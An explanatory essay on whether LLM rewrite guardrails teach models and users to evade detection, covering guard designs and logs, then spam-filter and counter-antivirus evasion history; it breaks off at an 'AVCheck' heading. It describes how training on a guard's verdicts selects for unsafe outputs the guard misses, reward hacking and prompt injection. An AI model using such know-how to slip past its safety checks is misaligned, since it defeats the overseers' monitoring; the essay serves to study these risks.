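# Do automatic rewrite guardrails teach models and users to evade detection?

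## What a rewrite guardrail does and where its edits go

Large language models, which are used in chatbots, search assistants and agents (systems in which a model carries out a task by operating other software), write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They sometimes write things their operators don't want sent out, such as dangerous instructions, private data, invented facts, or advice outside the remit of the service. Many operators therefore run a second program, called a guard, to check the text first. A guard is usually a trained classifier or another language model, and it marks each text as pass, edit or block. A rewrite guardrail combines a guard with an editor, which replaces a disallowed text with an allowed version instead of withholding it. Some do the same to the user's request before the model receives it.

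Rewriting is attractive because the user still gets an answer. But anyone who can compare the text before and after an edit learns what the guard changes and what it lets through. A person or model with that information may remove the harmful content from the next text, which is improvement, or keep it and change only the features the guard detects, which is evasion.

When a guard records fewer violations, the operator cannot tell from those records alone whether the system has become safer or its failures now evade detection, because the guard passes the text in either case. The same problem arose with junk email long before language models existed. AI developers are now recreating it, sometimes deliberately, by training models on their guards' corrections.

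### One request, from draft to log

Carolina Guide is an assistant that answers students' questions about academic policy at the University of South Carolina. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes five programs that run in a fixed order. Suppose a student asks whether one course can count towards two degrees. The first program classifies the request, and would refuse it outright if the student had asked for a course recommendation. The second finds the relevant passages in the university's published policies, and the third, a language model, drafts an answer with citations. The fourth, the guard, compares the draft with the university's rules against recommending courses, speculating and disclosing personal data. The fifth formats the answer and its sources for the student. The system logs every intermediate decision and output.

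At the guard's step the software corrects minor violations automatically and rejects drafts with major ones. A draft that explained the rule correctly and then strayed into a recommendation might therefore reach the student with the recommendation taken out. (Torkian and Zhou are not quite consistent here: in another passage, a fixed refusal overrides any draft that breaks a rule.)

A guard can miss an unsafe text, or it can treat a safe text as unsafe, which is a false positive. Recall is the share of unsafe texts it catches. Torkian and Zhou tried 14 unsafe queries on Carolina Guide and it refused 12, a recall of 86%. It answered 14 of 15 harmless queries, with one false positive. One of the two misses was a request for speculation, and the other was a question about the Aiken campus that the system answered using the Columbia campus's rules. With so few queries, one more miss would have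 lowered recall by seven percentage points. The test scored only refusals, so it doesn't measure how often the automatic corrections were right.

Operators can usually make a guardrail miss less harmful text if they accept more false alarms on safe text, or the reverse. The filter in IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, and the customer chooses the score at which it acts. A threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 catches more harmful text but also flags safe text, while 0.8 or 0.9 lets more harmful text through. Better guards reduce both errors but don't eliminate either. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) at Uber cut the rate of wrongly approved texts on their own benchmark to 4.7%, from 25.0% with a generic guard.

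### Blocking, redacting, rewriting and trying again

The simplest way to handle flagged text is to block it. IBM's filter replaces the text it flags with the notice "[Potentially harmful text removed]", so the user learns only that something was removed.

Redaction removes the offending words and leaves the rest. *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a filter for personally identifiable information (PII) that can replace a person's name with the tag {NAME}. Redaction can be shallow, as in a toy example from *Validator OnFail Actions*, the manual for Guardrails AI's software library of such checks. The example checks output against a list of two swear words. Given "damn you!", the "fix" setting deletes "damn" and returns "you!", which passes. An insult not on the list would pass unchanged.

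Rewriting replaces the original content with new content. The correction feature in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, still in preview, compares a model's answer with documents the customer supplies. If the answer gives an interest rate of 5% and the document gives 4.5%, the service returns a sentence with 4.5%. The feature corrects mismatches between answer and source, not harmful content. Its corrections are only as good as the documents, which Microsoft advises customers to keep accurate. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) describes a research system with an added step, in which one model explains in writing why a statement is false and another uses the explanation to repair it. The repair model's accuracy was 80.7%.

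Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, apply rewriting to unsafe requests. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, is a language model that fills in blanked-out words, and it can do so under either of two labels, "safe" or "unsafe". To judge a text, it estimates how probable the text is under each label and takes the difference:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score means the text fits the unsafe label better than the safe one, and the guard flags it. If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, a score of 0 means a 50% chance that the text is unsafe, and a score of 2 means about an 88% chance.

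The editor uses the same score, s, to choose which words to replace. It blanks out one word at a time, recalculates s, and ranks the words by how far s drops without them. It then blanks out the highest-ranked words and fills the gaps with the label set to "safe". A separate guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, checks the result. If Qwen3Guard still flags the text, the editor replaces more words until the text passes or the editing budget runs out.

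One of the requests Lek and colleagues tried was "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world." LLaDA-Guard rewrote it as "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe." The new request is harmless but on a different subject, so someone plotting a disaster novel would get an answer about cosmology.

With the largest budget, the editor converted 60.7% of prompts on average, meaning that Qwen3Guard accepted the edited versions. The rate was 99% on XSTest, a suite for finding overcautious models, 55% on ToxicChat and 17% on OpenAI's moderation set. Human readers might disagree with some of Qwen3Guard's decisions, and the figure doesn't measure whether the edits preserved the user's purpose. Repeated attempts also make a wrong acceptance more likely. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe texts will accept at least one of five unsafe versions about 23% of the time,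 if its errors are independent. Lek and colleagues present the rewriting as a proof of concept and warn that word-level scores could help someone "optimize around safety filters".

Some systems leave the editing to the model that wrote the draft. Under Guardrails AI's "reask" setting, the model receives a message stating which check failed, and in the toy example that message lists both forbidden words. The developer sets the number of attempts. For agents, *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) introduced Tri-Guard, which reads an agent's plan before the agent acts, classifies it as benign, in need of revision, or harmful, and writes feedback to accompany the decision. Existing guards had caught only 58.57% of the risks in plans affected by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. Even when a guard caught a risk, an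 allow-or-block signal alone did not reliably return the agent to the user's original task.

The guard in *SentGuard* (2026) checks an answer while the model is still producing it. Based on the guard's output, the operator can stop the answer, replace the rest with a refusal, or limit the rest to general safety information.

### What the log keeps

A system that edits text has at least two versions, the raw draft and the edited answer, as well as a verdict. Someone has to decide which of these to store, and sometimes does so without realizing it.

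Netresearch writes an extension that connects TYPO3, an open-source system for managing websites, to language models. Its *ADR-085* (2026), a design record dated 18 July, set out a guardrail with five verdicts: allow, redact, retry, require human approval, and deny. Responses in this software pass outward through a stack of layers, and Netresearch put the guardrail in the outermost one. By the time a response reached the guardrail, an inner layer had already saved a copy, which it kept for 24 hours. If a model repeated a password, the user saw a masked version, but the original remained in a store that other systems might share.

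Netresearch corrected the order a day later by moving the guardrail inside the storage layers. The guardrail now redacts text before it is stored, and denied responses are never stored. The change also fixed the retry verdict, which now sends the question to the model again instead of replaying the saved answer. Neither version covers streamed answers, which bypass the guardrail.

AWS deliberately made the opposite choice. Its masking applies to the live conversation. If a customer turns on logging, the log keeps the user's original request regardless of what the guardrail did to it, and the diagnostic trace returns the original name or number so that the customer's software can use it. AWS offers a separate tool for masking the logs.

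The TYPO3 arrangement looks better for privacy, but the AWS one looks better for finding out what a guard does to text, since nobody can reconstruct an edit from a store that holds only its result. The choice also matters if anyone later trains a model on the log. Raw drafts alone would include the faults that the guard removed, while edited answers alone would show what the guard accepts but not what was wrong with the drafts. A log with both versions and the verdict contains ready-made pairs of bad and good answers. Logs can also have systematic gaps. Engineers at Shopify found that their production data records successes, so it never includes the cases in which the model should have refused.

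### Three feedback paths

A stored edit can affect later text only if there is a feedback path, a route by which verdicts or edits reach whoever or whatever produces the next text. The three routes are through the user, within the session, and through training.

The user may see the edit. When Carolina Guide rejects a question as out of scope, it looks for related policies and offers the student alternative wordings, which the student can click to submit as new questions. The student can then compare a wording that failed with one written to comply. Torkian and Zhou intend this to rescue legitimate questions that contain a trigger word, and they leave what students do with it to future user studies. Designers decide how much to tell users. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, considered telling users which guardrail an answer had failed, but chose a single general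 message. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's decision record, gives cost, speed and a deadline as the reasons and does not mention secrecy. Even when users are told little, an attacker who can send unlimited queries and read every response, as Pal and colleagues assume, can work out the guardrail's verdicts by trial and error.

Within a session, a guardrail can send its verdict back to the model, as "reask" and Tri-Guard's feedback do. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. The correction exists only as text in the current conversation, so the next conversation starts without it. A chat system can also feed a correction back to the model by accident. If it puts the edited answer into the conversation history, the model's next reply will build on the edit as though the model had written it.

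The log can also become training data, which makes the effect last. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries answers of its own, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. Semantix, a software library, makes it very easy to go from guardrail to fine-tuning. In *Your AI Guardrail Is a Dead End. Ours Is a Feedback Loop*, Semantix's maker, Eland, gives the example of a model that must decline an invitation politely. A judge program scores the draft, "I'd rather gouge my eyes out than attend your event", at 0.23, with reasons. The model tries again, and a courteous refusal scores 0.94. Semantix saves both answers with their scores and exports the accepted one as a fine-tuning example. Eland presents the lack of human labelling as an advantage and expects the failure rate to drop with each round, though the same judge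 program both selects the examples and counts the failures.

Larger companies also train on what their systems record. NVIDIA's *Build Continuous Refining AI Agents with Data Flywheels*, a blueprint that is now deprecated, describes how to refine and redeploy models using production traffic logs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy among its sources of training data. Anthropic's notice also covers building tools that detect harmful content, so a flagged conversation may be used to build a guard instead of to train Claude.

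Retraining the guard is a different use of the log. The security company Sangfor has done this since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for attacks and harmful topics the company's guard has missed, generates new examples of them, and retrains the guard on those within 16 to 24 hours. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over. The model behind the guard stays the same, and the pressure is on attackers, who face a guard that keeps changing.

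A guard puts no pressure on the model if its edits follow none of the three paths. If the guard silently corrects a draft and nobody reads the log, the next draft comes from the same weights and instructions. A model that broke a rule in 3% of its answers last month will break it at the same rate this month, given similar questions. Carolina Guide is a borderline case. Torkian and Zhou record every guardrail event for auditing and "continuous improvement", but don't specify whether they mean to improve the guard, the instructions or a model. The drafts come from GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, and recording its mistakes does not change it. An engineer could create a slow, manual path by reading the log and rewording the model's instructions.

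### When the guard's verdict becomes the target

An open path carries the guard's assessment of a text, which is an imperfect measure of harm. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of them unsafe. A guard with the error rates from Carolina Guide's small test would catch about 86 of the unsafe drafts and pass 14. It would also wrongly stop one safe draft in 15, so 840 of the 900 safe drafts would pass. If the model were then fine-tuned on the 854 drafts that passed, and reproduced that mixture exactly, only 1.6% of its drafts would be unsafe, down from 10%. But every unsafe draft it still wrote would be of a kind the guard misses, so the guard's recall on this model would be zero and it would record no violations.

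Those drafts were under selection pressure, which is any process that makes texts with some property more common in the next round because they passed in this one. The pressure favoured safe drafts and unsafe drafts that the guard could not detect. The remaining 1.6% will not necessarily grow, but it tends to grow if something else rewards the harmful content, such as a sender's profit or a training score for finishing a task by any means. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model in reinforcement learning scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

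Finding those 14 drafts requires an independent check, meaning a human or automatic measure of safety that was not used in the editing or the training. Using a second model does not by itself make the check independent. Qwen3Guard is separate from LLaDA-Guard, but the editor keeps replacing words until Qwen3Guard classifies the result as safe, so Qwen3Guard's blind spots affect which rewrites count as safe.

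## Email spam: how senders changed when filters changed

Spam is bulk email that its recipients didn't ask for, and its history is a long public record of writers adapting to an automatic guard. A spam filter blocks messages but doesn't edit them, so the sender has no corrected version to copy and learns, at most, whether a message reached the inbox. Senders have a strong reason to find out, because a message in the junk folder earns almost nothing and rewording it is easy.

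### Rules and word counts

People wrote the first filters as lists of rules. A filter might delete any message with "Free softwares!!" in its subject line. *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (Brian Hayes, American Scientist, 2007) points out that this rule misses a message offering "Cheap softwares!!" SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, reduces the problem by combining hundreds of rules. Each rule looks for one feature, such as a scrambled spelling of Viagra, and carries a score. The program adds up the scores of the rules a message matches and treats the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5. Because the software is public, senders can also test a draft before mailing it and see which rules it matched, though nobody designed the software to give them this feedback.

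Hand-picked signs of spam tend to go out of date. Brunton's *Spam*, a 2013 history of junk email, describes an early filter whose designers assumed that spam rarely had attachments and almost never came from a university address. Within a few years, spammers were attaching viruses and forging or hijacking university addresses, so the assumptions caused the filter to make mistakes.

A statistical filter finds its own signs of spam in mail that the user has already sorted. The programmer Paul Graham popularized this approach with an essay called *A Plan for Spam*. In a follow-up, Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, gave the example of the word "cash", which might appear in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones. Those rates are 20% and 0.6%, so the word's spam probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose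 probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

Graham treated a message as spam if P was above 0.9. If a message is scored on two words, "cash" at 0.971 and another suspicious word at 0.9, P is 0.997 and the filter stops it. If the second word is instead at 0.2, perhaps because it is a colleague's name, P falls to 0.893 and the message gets through.

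Other programmers had built filters like this in the 1990s, but they had too many false positives for people to trust them. According to Brunton, one of them wrongly stopped 1.16% of legitimate mail, or about one message in 86. Graham's filter wrongly stopped 0.03% of his own legitimate mail, or about one message in 3,300.

### Two forecasts

Graham argued that a filter of this kind is hard to trick because a sender can get past it only by using fewer incriminating words or more innocent ones. The most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and terms from their work, which differ for every recipient and which the sender doesn't know. Odd spellings don't help for long, since a filter soon treats "Freee" as a sign of spam. That leaves the sender with a vaguer sales pitch, and it is hard to sell a mortgage without writing "mortgage" or "rate". Graham expected future spam to be a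 line of bland text followed by a link. Filters would then have to rely on the link and on the headers, the technical lines at the top of an email that record where it came from.

Graham also argued that good enough filters would stop spammers by making spam unprofitable. Response rates could be as low as 15 per million messages, and one spammer charged $22,000 to mail a list of 250 million addresses. If filters cut responses by a factor of 100, he reasoned, that mailing would be worth $220, which would probably not cover its costs.

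*Arms Race*, an undated blog post, made the opposite forecast about what would happen when large internet providers adopted statistical filters, often called Bayesian filters after the theorem behind them. It predicted that the filters would be "largely useless" three months after a big provider installed them. According to the post, every earlier technique had worked well for its first users and then failed once a major provider adopted it. In the post's view, the biggest spammers talked to each other regularly, so a trick one of them discovered would soon reach the rest.

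That forecast was wrong. In *Email Spam Filtering*, a review of the field, Cormack (2008) called the filters of the time "remarkably effective". Brunton found that heavily modified Bayesian filters were still the default approach in 2013, and that Hotmail and Gmail used them alongside other techniques. Hayes searched 88,324 spam messages from three years of personal mail for 113 spellings of Viagra. The filter on Hayes's computer had sent all but a very few of them to the junk folder, regardless of spelling.

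This may be partly because senders could not see what the filter was doing. Some spammers tried to corrupt learning filters by padding messages with irrelevant text. According to Hayes, a review by John Graham-Cumming concluded that this would probably succeed only if the spammer could find out which messages had fooled the filter. Frequent retraining was an effective defence. A spammer can learn very little about a filter trained on one person's mail on that person's computer, but can learn more about a provider's shared filter by opening an account there and watching what arrives.

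Graham's hope that spam would become unprofitable was wrong too. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) put spam at about 10% of email in 1998 and as much as 90% at the time of writing. But the senders changed. Graham had predicted that filters would most hurt "opt-in" marketers, companies that bought addresses, claimed the owners had agreed to receive mail, and didn't hide their identities. According to Brunton, this is what happened. American law required commercial senders to include items such as unsubscribe links and disclaimers, and filters could easily recognize this standard wording, so senders who complied reached fewer inboxes. Filters and lawsuits together drove out most of these companies. The spammers who remained were criminals, who were more adaptable and much harder to stop.

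Filtering changed who sent spam as well as what they sent. It removed the senders who were easiest to identify, who were also the least harmful.

### Twelve years of spam against six releases of one filter

*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010) is the most direct attempt to measure how spam responded to filters. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran each of 2,223,353 spam messages from between 1998 and 2010 through six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002, 2003, 2004, 2005, 2007 and 2009. They count about 14.4 million evaluations, although six passes over that many messages would come to 13.3 million. They switched off the rules that consult outside blacklists, because nobody had kept all the old lists, so the results concern only the messages themselves.

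An average message matched the most new rules from a release in the year that release came out, and fewer in later years. The 2009 release was the exception, probably because it was too recent for senders to have reacted. The rules in the oldest release lost their effect more slowly than those in later releases.

They also checked which release matched the most rules on each message, this time using all of a release's rules. By this measure, releases tended to do best on spam from the year before they came out, which makes sense if developers write rules for spam they have already seen. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best detector for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

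That drop does not necessarily mean that 3.2.0 missed more spam than before. "Best" means only that it matched more rules than its five rivals, and one rival was the 2009 release, whose developers had seen the spam of 2007 and 2008. Guerra and colleagues also grouped the messages by which releases caught them. Release 3.2.0 flagged 98% of the largest group, which they call "classical" spam, and practically all of the second largest. Together these two groups made up 77% of the messages.

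A third group, 12% of the archive, fits the idea of evasion much better. Release 3.2.0, which came out in 2007, caught almost none of these messages. They had made up less than 10% of spam each year until then, but their share began to grow after the release. The 2009 release caught almost all of them.

Guerra and colleagues compared how common each spam technique was before and after SpamAssassin added a rule for it. Most declined, but some became several times more common.

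| Feature of the message | Year of the rule | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid message ID in the style of Microsoft Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Email address for asking to be removed from the list | 2002 | 11% | 0% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer introduces itself with a numeric address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
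| Drug names in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Senders could easily drop the first two features, but doing so didn't help recipients, because a message with a normal subject line is just as much of a nuisance as one in capitals. Dropping the third, the offer of removal, arguably left recipients worse off. It was one of the few courtesies in early spam, but filters had become able to reliably recognize spam by it.

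Of the ten techniques that grew the most, five involve how the sending computer introduces itself to the receiving one. A likely explanation is that spammers were moving to botnets, networks of hijacked computers, in these years. A botnet's owner can rewrite a sales pitch in minutes but has less control over how thousands of other people's machines appear to receiving computers. If the botnet was still worth having, the sender would accept a higher SpamAssassin score.

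### Extinction, co-existence and slow change

Pu and Webb had described both outcomes in 2006, in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*. They used "extinction" for techniques whose use fell to zero or nearly zero during the study, and "co-existence" for those that stayed in use to the end even though filters could detect them. Irwin and Friedman report in *Spam Construction Trends* that, of 495 SpamAssassin tests, Pu and Webb classed 236 as extinct and 64 as co-existent. The other 195 fluctuated too much to fit either pattern.

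Irwin and Friedman repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages, mostly from South African mail servers, and found 316 tests extinct and 197 co-existent. About half of the tests were extinct in both studies, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because Irwin and Friedman had to use their own criteria. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria, and the new ones also counted a test as extinct if it had hardly ever matched any messages.

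Guerra and colleagues suggest that old and new spamming techniques coexisted because there were many spammers, some of whom used old mailing software or still believed in old methods. In 2010 the newest filter release was the best detector for only 60% of spam, and older releases did better on much of the rest. Hayes found the same pattern in a personal collection of spam, where the most common forms of "Viagra" were the plain ones, despite the many disguised spellings. These senders may also have been under little pressure to change, since some recipients had poor filters or none, and a few people presumably looked in their junk folders and bought something.

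SpamAssassin's 2009 release added 92 rules and removed 253 that seemed no longer useful. Guerra and colleagues noticed that spam best detected by the 2007 release was becoming more common again in 2010. They suspect that some senders had returned to methods the newer release no longer covered well, and they propose running old and new filters together.

Terry Sullivan of the Anti-Spam Research Group analyzed about 2,500 messages from two and a half years to test the common belief that spam is volatile. Sullivan's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003) concluded that spam changes "*very* slowly", with occasional bursts. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary of the later write-up, Sullivan reduced the SpamAssassin results for these messages to two dimensions, one that stayed the same over time and captured 70% of the information, and one that changed and captured 16%.

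Both findings can be true, since Sullivan measured what spam messages have in common, while Guerra and colleagues followed individual rules, many of which developers had written because a technique was popular at the time. Spammers can keep most of a message the same while replacing its most recognizable details every year.

In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) tested how well a statistical filter works when nobody updates it, by training it on progressively older messages and having it sort the most recent month's mail. ("Ham" means legitimate mail.) They measured error as the chance that the filter rates a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message. In one mailbox, this rose from 0.02% to between 0.1% and 0.2% when the training mail was six or seven months old. In the other, it rose from about 0.015% to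 0.025% over a longer period, a difference small enough to be noise.

Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, found even more stability. Filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 or 2015 were accurate on spam from the whole 2000–2016 period. This is weak evidence, however, because all the legitimate mail came from Enron, which collapsed in 2001, so a filter could do well by recognizing that company's business vocabulary.

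### What the dates cannot settle

When a spam technique declines after developers publish a rule against it, the rule is probably the cause in many cases, and Guerra and colleagues mostly read their results this way. However, several other things would produce the same pattern.

The most important alternative explanation is how developers choose what to write rules for. They notice a technique when it is common, and if its use has peaked, it will fall with or without a rule. Many spam campaigns are also short. In Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006), a member of the company's anti-spam team recalled predicting that messages headed "Dan Rather must be fired!" would last less than ten days. They lasted nine, and runs of spam promoting stocks usually lasted about a week. A rule aimed at one of those campaigns would soon have stopped matching even if no spammer knew about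 it. Short campaigns explain less about techniques that many campaigns shared for years, such as the fake Outlook IDs.

In at least one case, spammers began to abandon a trick before the filter rules credited with defeating it came out. Pu and Webb found that spammers' use of HTML, the code behind web pages, to disguise words began to decline at the end of 2003, and they credited filters. Guerra and colleagues traced the relevant SpamAssassin rules to release 3.0.0 and took this as support. But that release came out in June 2004, about six months after the decline began, so its rules can't have started it. Other filters may have, since Graham was already describing one such trick as easy to ignore in December 2002.

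The archive also changed. Bruce Guenter, who collected the messages using bait addresses, explains in *SPAM Archive* that one trap accepted mail sent to any name at its domain. It received so much spam during 2006 that he switched it off, which is why the archive has fewer messages for 2007. Most of the drop in release 3.2.0's share falls between those two years. Guenter says the lost messages were duplicates of spam that other traps received, so the archive should still contain the same variety of spam, though the proportions may have changed. If the trap attracted many copies of a few campaigns that 3.2.0 detected well, switching it off would have lowered the release's share even if spammers had changed nothing. Guerra and colleagues do not discuss this.

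Events unrelated to filtering can also change the volume of spam. In one of the mailboxes that Martins da Cruz and Cormack studied, spam fell abruptly in late 2008, when the hosting company McColo, which served major spammers, went offline. Wang and colleagues list new tactics, better filters and new laws as possible reasons for a swing in volume in 2002, but can't separate their effects.

To show that a filter caused spammers to change their messages, researchers would need a comparison, for example between changes in the spam sent to a provider that had installed a new rule and changes in the spam sent to other providers. An archive of mail sent to trap addresses can't provide this comparison, because it mixes mail from senders who faced many different filters. It does show that SpamAssassin's newest rules routinely became less useful, whatever the cause, and that its developers had to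 keep writing more.

### Telling senders who complained

Mailbox providers also tell senders about unwanted mail more deliberately. When someone presses the "report spam" button, many providers send a report to the company responsible for the message, an arrangement called a complaint feedback loop. Such loops had existed for more than a decade by the time *Complaint Feedback Loop Operational Recommendations* (Falk, 2011), also known as RFC 6449, set out common practice.

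Providers originally offered these reports only to other network operators, who had good reason to stop the spam. According to the approval notice from the IESG, the body that reviews internet standards, operators used them to find compromised networks and fraudulent accounts. Commercial senders now receive reports too, and their motives are mixed. An honest company that gets many complaints might discover that it has been mailing people who never signed up and change how it collects addresses, but a dishonest one can delete the complainers from its list and keep mailing everyone else.

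Suppose such a company sends an unwanted advert to a million people and 3,000 of them complain. It removes those 3,000 from its list and sends another advert the next week. The people most likely to complain have gone, so perhaps only 1,000 do so this time. The complaint rate has fallen from 0.3% to about 0.1%, and a provider that judges senders by complaints will think better of this one, even though 997,000 people have received another message they didn't want. The practice is hard to condemn outright because it spares the 3,000 who complained, but the company has changed only whom it sends adverts to.

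Providers can guard against this in two main ways. They can vet applicants, checking at least that a company really controls the computers or domain it wants reports about. Vetting keeps outsiders from reading complaints about another company's mail, but it doesn't reveal what a company will do with complaints about its own. Providers can also redact the complainer's address, but a sender can still identify who complained by putting a different code in every copy of a message, for example in the unsubscribe link. Removing all such codes may leave an honest sender unable to investigate complaints.

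A third option is to tell senders only the total number of complaints. M3AAWG, an industry group against email abuse, lists Gmail's feedback loop and one of Microsoft's as "aggregated". A sender who learns that 0.3% of recipients complained about a campaign knows that something is wrong with it, but can't tell which recipients to remove from the mailing list.

Feedback loops are the closest precedent for sharing a guardrail's log with the people or models whose text it checks. Sharing a log also involves choosing between individual reports and totals. A spam complaint identifies a message that somebody disliked, but a log that pairs each rejected draft with its edited version also shows a wording that passed.

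### From wording to identity

Graham's prediction about the form of spam was more accurate than his prediction that spam would disappear. Wang and colleagues studied 5.5 million messages from the same archive, up to 2013. The share with embedded web pages fell suddenly after 2009, and the share with links rose sharply after 2011. Many of the links led to legitimate sites such as Facebook, which made it harder for filters to judge a message by where its links went.

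Filters came to depend on headers, as Graham had also expected. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack removed the headers from the messages in one mailbox, the filter's error rose nearly tenfold. In the other mailbox, the filter worked almost as well on headers alone as on whole messages, and much worse on the body alone. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers rewrote their text to get past filters but changed their distribution networks much less often.

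Headers are easy to forge, however, so providers needed a way to verify who had sent a message. They now rely mainly on three standards. SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM attaches a digital signature that ties the message to a domain. DMARC lets the owner say what should happen to a message that fails these checks. Once a provider knows which domain is responsible for a message, it can keep a record of that domain's behaviour, including how often people complain about it. Feedback loops are also moving towards identifying senders by domain. Abusix's *Mastering Complaint Feedback Loops* describes a scheme in which senders state where they want complaints delivered and use a DKIM signature to prove that the request is theirs.

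Large providers now require senders to meet these standards, and a spammer can't do so by rewording a message. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, make unsubscribing easy and keep complaints low (Google's limit is 0.3%). In May 2025, Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com.

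Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google calculates this itself, and the figure can't include unwanted mail that its filters miss and its users don't report. In 2023 Google said it was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Even one miss for every thousand blocked would put about 15 million a day into people's inboxes. Guenter's remaining traps were still collecting spam in August 2026.

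Authentication shows which domain is responsible for a message, but not whether anybody wanted it. A spammer can register a new domain, set up all three standards correctly and send mail until complaints accumulate. Taking over a genuine account works even better, because the messages come from the right servers with a valid signature and benefit from the domain's good reputation.

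## Malware: what happens when authors can check the scanner's verdict

Spammers usually had to learn about a provider's filter by opening an account and watching what reached the inbox. People who write malware (software that damages, spies on or takes over other people's computers) can learn faster because anyone can buy an antivirus program. They can run it on an unfinished file and see the verdict before any victim receives the file.

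Antivirus programs detect malware in three main ways. Signature detection compares a file with patterns taken from known malware, such as a distinctive run of bytes. It is reliable on files that analysts have already examined, but can miss an altered copy. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does when it runs, such as whether it starts encrypting a user's documents. Machine-learned detection uses a classifier trained on many harmful and harmless files to estimate whether a new file is harmful. It can catch malware that nobody has analysed if the file resembles something in the training data. Most products combine all three.

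### Who learns from a shared scan

VirusTotal is a website that runs an uploaded file through dozens of antivirus products and lists the ones that flag it. A hospital technician who uploads a suspicious attachment gets all these results at once, and security companies get a sample to study. A company whose product missed the file can then add a way to detect it. But a malware author who uploads the same file also learns which products detect it. VirusTotal can't easily help the technician without also helping the malware author, and email's complaint feedback loops have the same problem.

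But an author who uploads unreleased malware to VirusTotal also gives a copy to the people trying to stop it because, as heise online's *Operation Endgame* points out, VirusTotal stores every file. If 20 of 60 products flag the file, the author learns that the other 40 miss it, but some of those 40 may detect it by the following week because of the upload.

Criminal services solved this problem for their customers by selling verdicts without passing the files on. Police and courts call them counter-antivirus services.

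### Scan4You

Scan4You, the best known of these services, opened in 2009 and was run from Latvia by Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs. Diaz (2020) identified anonymity as its key feature in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, the opinion that upheld Bondars's conviction on appeal. Unlike other scanning services, Scan4You didn't report results to antivirus companies. Its website carried the banner "Online Anonymous Virus and Malware Scan".

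Scan4You was cheap, at 15 cents for a single scan or $30 a month for 100,000 (about 0.03 cents each), according to *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* by the security company Trend Micro. Trend Micro, which began looking into the service in 2012, estimates that Scan4You could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013. That is little compared with what criminals could make from online banking fraud.

One Scan4You customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from American shops, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. The intrusion cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. He connected Scan4You directly to the toolkit,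 so Citadel's users could check a file without visiting the website. Checking the scanner's verdict had become a routine step in making malware, like the automatic tests a software company runs before a release.

Bondars argued that Scan4You was a legitimate service and that people had good reasons to want anonymous scans. Neither the jury nor the appeal judges accepted this. Diaz cited evidence that the two men advertised on hacking forums, used the tool to develop their own malware and worried in private messages about being caught. The jury convicted Bondars of conspiracy and of aiding computer intrusions, but acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud.

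The trial court put the losses at $20.5 billion. That figure is a poor measure of the harm the verdicts caused, because some of the intrusions would presumably have succeeded without them. A determined author could have bought the antivirus products and tested files against each. The court records establish that people behind some very damaging malware thought private verdicts were worth paying for and used them while developing it.

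Scan4You was also less private than advertised. According to Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*, the operators had switched off the reports that antivirus software normally sends back about scanned files. But Scan4You also let customers check whether security companies had blacklisted a web address, and those queries went to Trend Micro's servers. Malware authors usually checked their addresses just before starting a campaign, so Trend Micro could see which addresses they were about to use and in many cases blocked them first.

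Scan4You went offline in May 2017, after its operators were arrested. Trend Micro expected the customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only other major service still running, but saw no significant growth there and concluded that most had stopped using public services of this kind. That conclusion may be too optimistic, because Trend Micro could see only checks of web addresses and would have missed customers who scanned only files. It would also have missed anyone who built a private scanner, and it suspects that some of these services began as criminal groups' internal tools.

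### AVCheck

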